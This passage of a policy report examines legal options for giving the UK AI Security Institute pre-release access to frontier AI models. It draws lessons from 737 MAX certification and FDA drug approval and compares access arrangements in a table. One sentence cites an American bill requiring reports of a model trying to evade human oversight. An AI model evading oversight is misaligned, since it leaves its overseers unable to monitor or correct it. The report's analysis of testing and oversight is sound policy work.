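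This is a better design than ControlAI's, but if the limits are too strict, the regulator could let a model go ahead while the testers knew of a serious flaw. The law could list in advance the few things that testers must report, such as a refusal of access or a finding above a stated level of danger, so that developers would know what they were risking.

The rules may also soon be out of date. Ritchie and his co-authors suggest deciding which models a law covers by how much computation went into training them, but they note that newer reasoning models also gain ability from the computation they use while answering, which a training threshold misses. In a September 2024 paper, the Tony Blair Institute judged that models at the time posed limited security risks and did not justify restrictive rules, but Mythos undermined that judgement less than two years later.

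The institute's remedy has lasted better. Parliament would set out the duty and leave thresholds, kinds of access and test methods to departments and expert bodies, which can change them more easily. Ritchie and colleagues also suggest a threshold that adjusts itself, covering any model trained with at least a tenth of the computation used for the largest model at the time. If the largest used 5 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25, and it would rise when a new model used more. It would still miss a small model that was unusually capable in biology. Delegation also gives ministers wide discretion, which critics of the October cyber amendment already dislike.

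The hardest objection to a legal duty in Britain is that the British market is small. Ritchie and colleagues warn of "regulatory flight", in which companies leave a small market to avoid its rules, and they think the EU is more likely than Britain to change what companies do worldwide. In response, they propose basing the rules on what companies have already promised and what the EU already requires, so that complying with British law costs little extra.

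That reply works only if the law requires testing at the right time. Suppose a new model would earn a developer £100 million a month more than its old one, £4 million of it in Britain. If the law requires testing before the British launch, the developer can launch everywhere else on time and delay the British launch by a month, at a cost of £4 million. UK AISI would then be testing a model that the rest of the world was already using. If the law requires testing before the first launch anywhere, a month's delay costs £100 million, and the developer may prefer not to launch in Britain. The duty is much easier to accept if testing happens while the developer is still preparing the launch, because the added delay may then be close to zero.

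Opponents also argue that keeping a model out of Britain would not protect the country from its dangers. A virus designed abroad with AI would cross the border anyway, and Britain would lack the best model to help fight it. Ritchie accepts this argument for cases where defence is easier than attack, but he thinks that making a deadly virus is much easier than stopping one. He adds that a regulator need not block models automatically. Britain can also lose early releases without a legal duty, as happened with Mythos 5.1.

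### Aircraft certification and the 737 MAX

Ritchie and colleagues point out that the law covers aircraft and medicines at several stages. Manufacturers must show that the product is safe enough to sell, and pilots or doctors must then use it properly. Both industries have long been subject to the kind of power Britain is considering.

In the United States, an airline cannot carry passengers on a new type of airliner until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified the design. The FAA does not have enough engineers to check every part, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to do much of the checking on its behalf. The FAA relied heavily on this system for the Boeing 737 MAX. The aircraft had new software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down based on readings from a single sensor. Boeing made the software more powerful during development, but the FAA officials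 responsible for pilot training did not know the full extent of the change. Faulty sensor readings activated the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

A congressional committee concluded in 2020 that Boeing's engineers had made faulty assumptions, that its managers had not been open, and that the FAA's oversight had been "grossly insufficient". The FAA had the power to refuse certification but did not know enough to use it. A law that only entitled officials to read a developer's own test results would have the same weakness. UK AISI's own staff attack models, which is better protection, but they still rely on the developer for versions with reduced safeguards and for information about training.

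The case also includes an encouraging precedent for countries that depend on foreign technology. Britain's aviation regulator closed British airspace to the 737 MAX on 12 March 2019, a day before the FAA grounded the aircraft, and did not need American permission. A similar ban on an AI model would protect Britain less because, unlike an aircraft, an AI agent can attack a British hospital from a server in another country.

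The comparison with aviation also fails because AI testers have no equivalent way to estimate the risk of rare failures. Aviation engineers aim to keep catastrophic failures of a system below about one in a billion flight hours, and they can estimate the risk from the known failure rates of the system's parts. In AI testing, 300 test runs without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 1%. Certifying an airliner also takes years, which is longer than most AI models stay at the frontier.

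### Drug approval, its delays and its benefits

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can keep a drug off the market until it is satisfied with the evidence. Its most famous success was delaying thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries. From 1960, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept asking for more data on the drug. In 1962 Congress strengthened the law, requiring companies to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe.

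Economists have tried to measure the harm from this caution. Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the 1962 law had more than halved the number of new drugs and harmed patients on balance. But drug discovery also slowed in Britain during those years, so the law probably caused only part of the decline.

Later evidence comes from a 1992 reform under which companies pay fees so that the FDA can hire more reviewers and meet deadlines. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster approvals had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn as unsafe had led to the loss of at most about 56,000. But that same year, Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, though FDA staff disputed their data.

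The fees are the most useful part of this history for AI, because they shortened the delay without removing the FDA's power to refuse approval. The Tony Blair Institute sees a strong case for exploring industry contributions to the cost of AI safety testing. Carpenter's finding suggests that fixed testing windows are risky, because testers who are running out of time may pass a model they would have questioned with another week.

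Evidence from medicines also gives some support to the fear about small markets. Patricia Danzon and two colleagues studied 85 drugs in 25 countries in the 1990s and found that companies launched drugs later, or not at all, where they expected low prices or small sales.

But a drug trial compares patients who have a particular illness, while a general-purpose model has no single use to test. The case for holding back a dangerous model is also stronger, because a criminal can use it to harm people who have never touched it, while a bad drug mostly harms the people who take it. However, a patent protects a drug for years, so a delay of a few months does less damage to a drug company than to an AI developer with a short lead. Nobody has produced estimates like Philipson's for delaying an AI model.

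### Designs between a promise and a licence

The lightest legal duty is a duty to notify. A developer might have to tell officials that a new model is coming, as EU law already requires for the most capable models, or that something has gone wrong. Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026) describes an American bill that would give developers seven days to report events such as a model trying to evade human oversight or someone stealing its weights. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* said in October that the British plans for the cyber bill also involve reporting serious incidents and near misses. Polo warned that this duty might fall only on the operators of essential services that suffer an attack, and not on AI companies.

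Giving notice of a coming model would take developers little effort, and UK AISI would learn which models it was not getting to test. However, notice alone would not let anyone examine those models.

A stronger law would let officials request access for a fixed period. RUSI asks whether the 30 days in the American order are the minimum needed for a cyber review or "simply the period that proved negotiable". Whatever the period, the law would also need to specify computing capacity, because two developers could each provide 14 days of access but allow very different amounts of testing. A typical GPT-6 Astra run on UK AISI's hardest network took almost two days. In 14 days, testers who could run one copy of such a model at a time would complete about 7 runs, while testers with 30 copies would complete about 210. If all the runs were clean, the first group could rule out only failure rates above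 35%, while the second could rule out any above 1.4%.

A power to delay release would go further, because officials could act on what they found. The Tony Blair Institute lists it as an option but notes that Britain would struggle to block a release worldwide without other countries' help. It also suggests that ministers could hold enforcement powers until a regulator exists, with safeguards against political misuse. In the United States, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a plan for an independent agency to vet models, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Faegre Drinker (2026). The agency would be based on FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Such a body could draw on the industry's money and expertise, though the 737 MAX shows the danger of relying too much on either.

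Governments can also use their spending as leverage. The Tony Blair Institute mentions withholding public contracts, or access to resources such as UK Biobank, a large collection of health data. The state directs about 45% of spending in the British economy, according to Ritchie and colleagues, though most of that money has nothing to do with AI. A contract condition avoids many arguments about jurisdiction, because a foreign company accepts it when it chooses to bid. But the condition has no effect on a company that does not want the work, and a department that badly needs a model may waive it. Britain would also have to revise its memorandum with Google DeepMind, which rules out linking cooperation to contracts.

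Finally, a University of Surrey paper published after the June export restrictions recommends that governments negotiate guarantees of access with each other instead of through commercial contracts. Britain would then deal directly with the US government, which interrupted its access in September. A guarantee from Washington would be worth more than one from a company, but a president who dislikes the agreement may be able to abandon it.

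The Tony Blair Institute proposes a related arrangement, mutual recognition, in which Britain would not repeat safety tests that another participating country had already done. Developers would have to show their models to fewer governments, which would reduce the risk of leaks. But Britain would rely on American tests that it might not be allowed to see in full. Foreign aviation regulators similarly relied on the FAA's work when they accepted the 737 MAX.

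### Needing early access less

Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose instead that UK AISI should depend less on seeing models before release. One of their suggestions is to build up the British industry that tests and certifies AI systems. Several other national institutes already use UK AISI's free evaluation software, Inspect, and with steady funding it could become the standard tool. UK AISI could also help set the requirements for firms that check AI used in critical infrastructure, and the national accreditation body could certify the firms that met them. This would take the institute beyond security research, so ministers would first have to widen its mandate.

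They would also have the institute concentrate on a few neglected research problems, such as verification and how to identify AI agents and trace what they do. They think the institute is well placed to act as an honest broker between countries because neither the United States nor China created it.

The main attraction of this work is that it would continue even if the US government objected to early access. UK AISI has also learned a great deal from released models, including Mythos 5. Open models match the cyber abilities of closed ones within months, so UK AISI could study similar abilities later even if every closed developer refused it access.

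But several months is a long time if a model can find thousands of vulnerabilities, and tests on an open model do not show how well the safeguards on a closed one work. Early access may also help the institute recruit scientists, because few other employers can offer them such work. The proposal is a good way to limit the damage from an interruption, but it does not replace testing before release.

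### Four arrangements compared

American law has a standard for agreements of this kind. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States reviews foreign investments for security risks and can require companies to sign agreements that reduce those risks. These agreements must be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce, according to *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a Homeland Security News Wire article by someone who used to negotiate them.

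The author finds that the White House accord of September falls far short of this standard. It states what the companies "believe" they "should" do, so no one can prove they have broken it, and it uses the firmer "will" only to commit them to regular meetings. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, similarly objects that the companies remain free to define their own oversight. OpenAI's memorandum with Britain would do no better, because it is loosely worded.

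The table applies the same standard to access. An arrangement is effective if testers get enough access in time to influence the release. It is verifiable if outsiders can check that a developer has complied, and enforceable if someone can penalise a developer that has not. The last row describes a hypothetical British duty that would require notice of each frontier model and 30 days' access before its first release anywhere, with a public register of tests and a separate regulator to impose fines.

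| Arrangement | Effective? | Verifiable? | Monitorable and enforceable? | Who can end it? | Does it reach foreign developers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK agreements | Often, with deep access to some models | Hardly, because the detailed terms are secret | UK AISI can monitor what it receives, but there is no penalty | The developer, or its home government through pressure | Yes, if they agree |
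| American review | Possibly for cyber risks, for up to 30 days | No, because the threshold is classified and the framework unpublished | No penalty in the order, but officials can threaten export controls | The president; a developer can also decline | Only if they volunteer, and officials have little leverage over them |
| EU law | Untested, and the right of access is clear only once a model is on the market | Partly, because the criteria are public but the Commission's requests are not | Yes on paper, with deadlines and fines | EU legislators, or in practice the Commission by not enforcing it | Yes, if they place the model on the EU market |
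| Hypothetical British duty | Probably, if it guarantees computing capacity and a version with reduced safeguards | Yes, through the register | Yes, but fines are hard to collect from a company with no British assets | Parliament, or in practice ministers by not enforcing it; a binding foreign order could block it | Yes, if they have British business they want to keep |

The EU's position may improve. Stephenson Harwood's *Neural Network* (2026) reports that the Commission is to have its own technical means of evaluating models, so that its judgments depend less on developers' documents. Until it has them, the Commission could be in the FAA's position, with strong powers but little independent knowledge.

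The British duty looks good in the table partly because nobody has had to negotiate or enforce it. A real bill would probably lose some of its features in Parliament, likely including the guarantee of a version with reduced safeguards, since developers can cite the July incident as a reason to refuse. A minister who wanted a new data centre or better relations with Washington could also quietly decide not to fine a company that had withheld a model. The law could make this harder by requiring ministers to publish every exemption and the reason for it.
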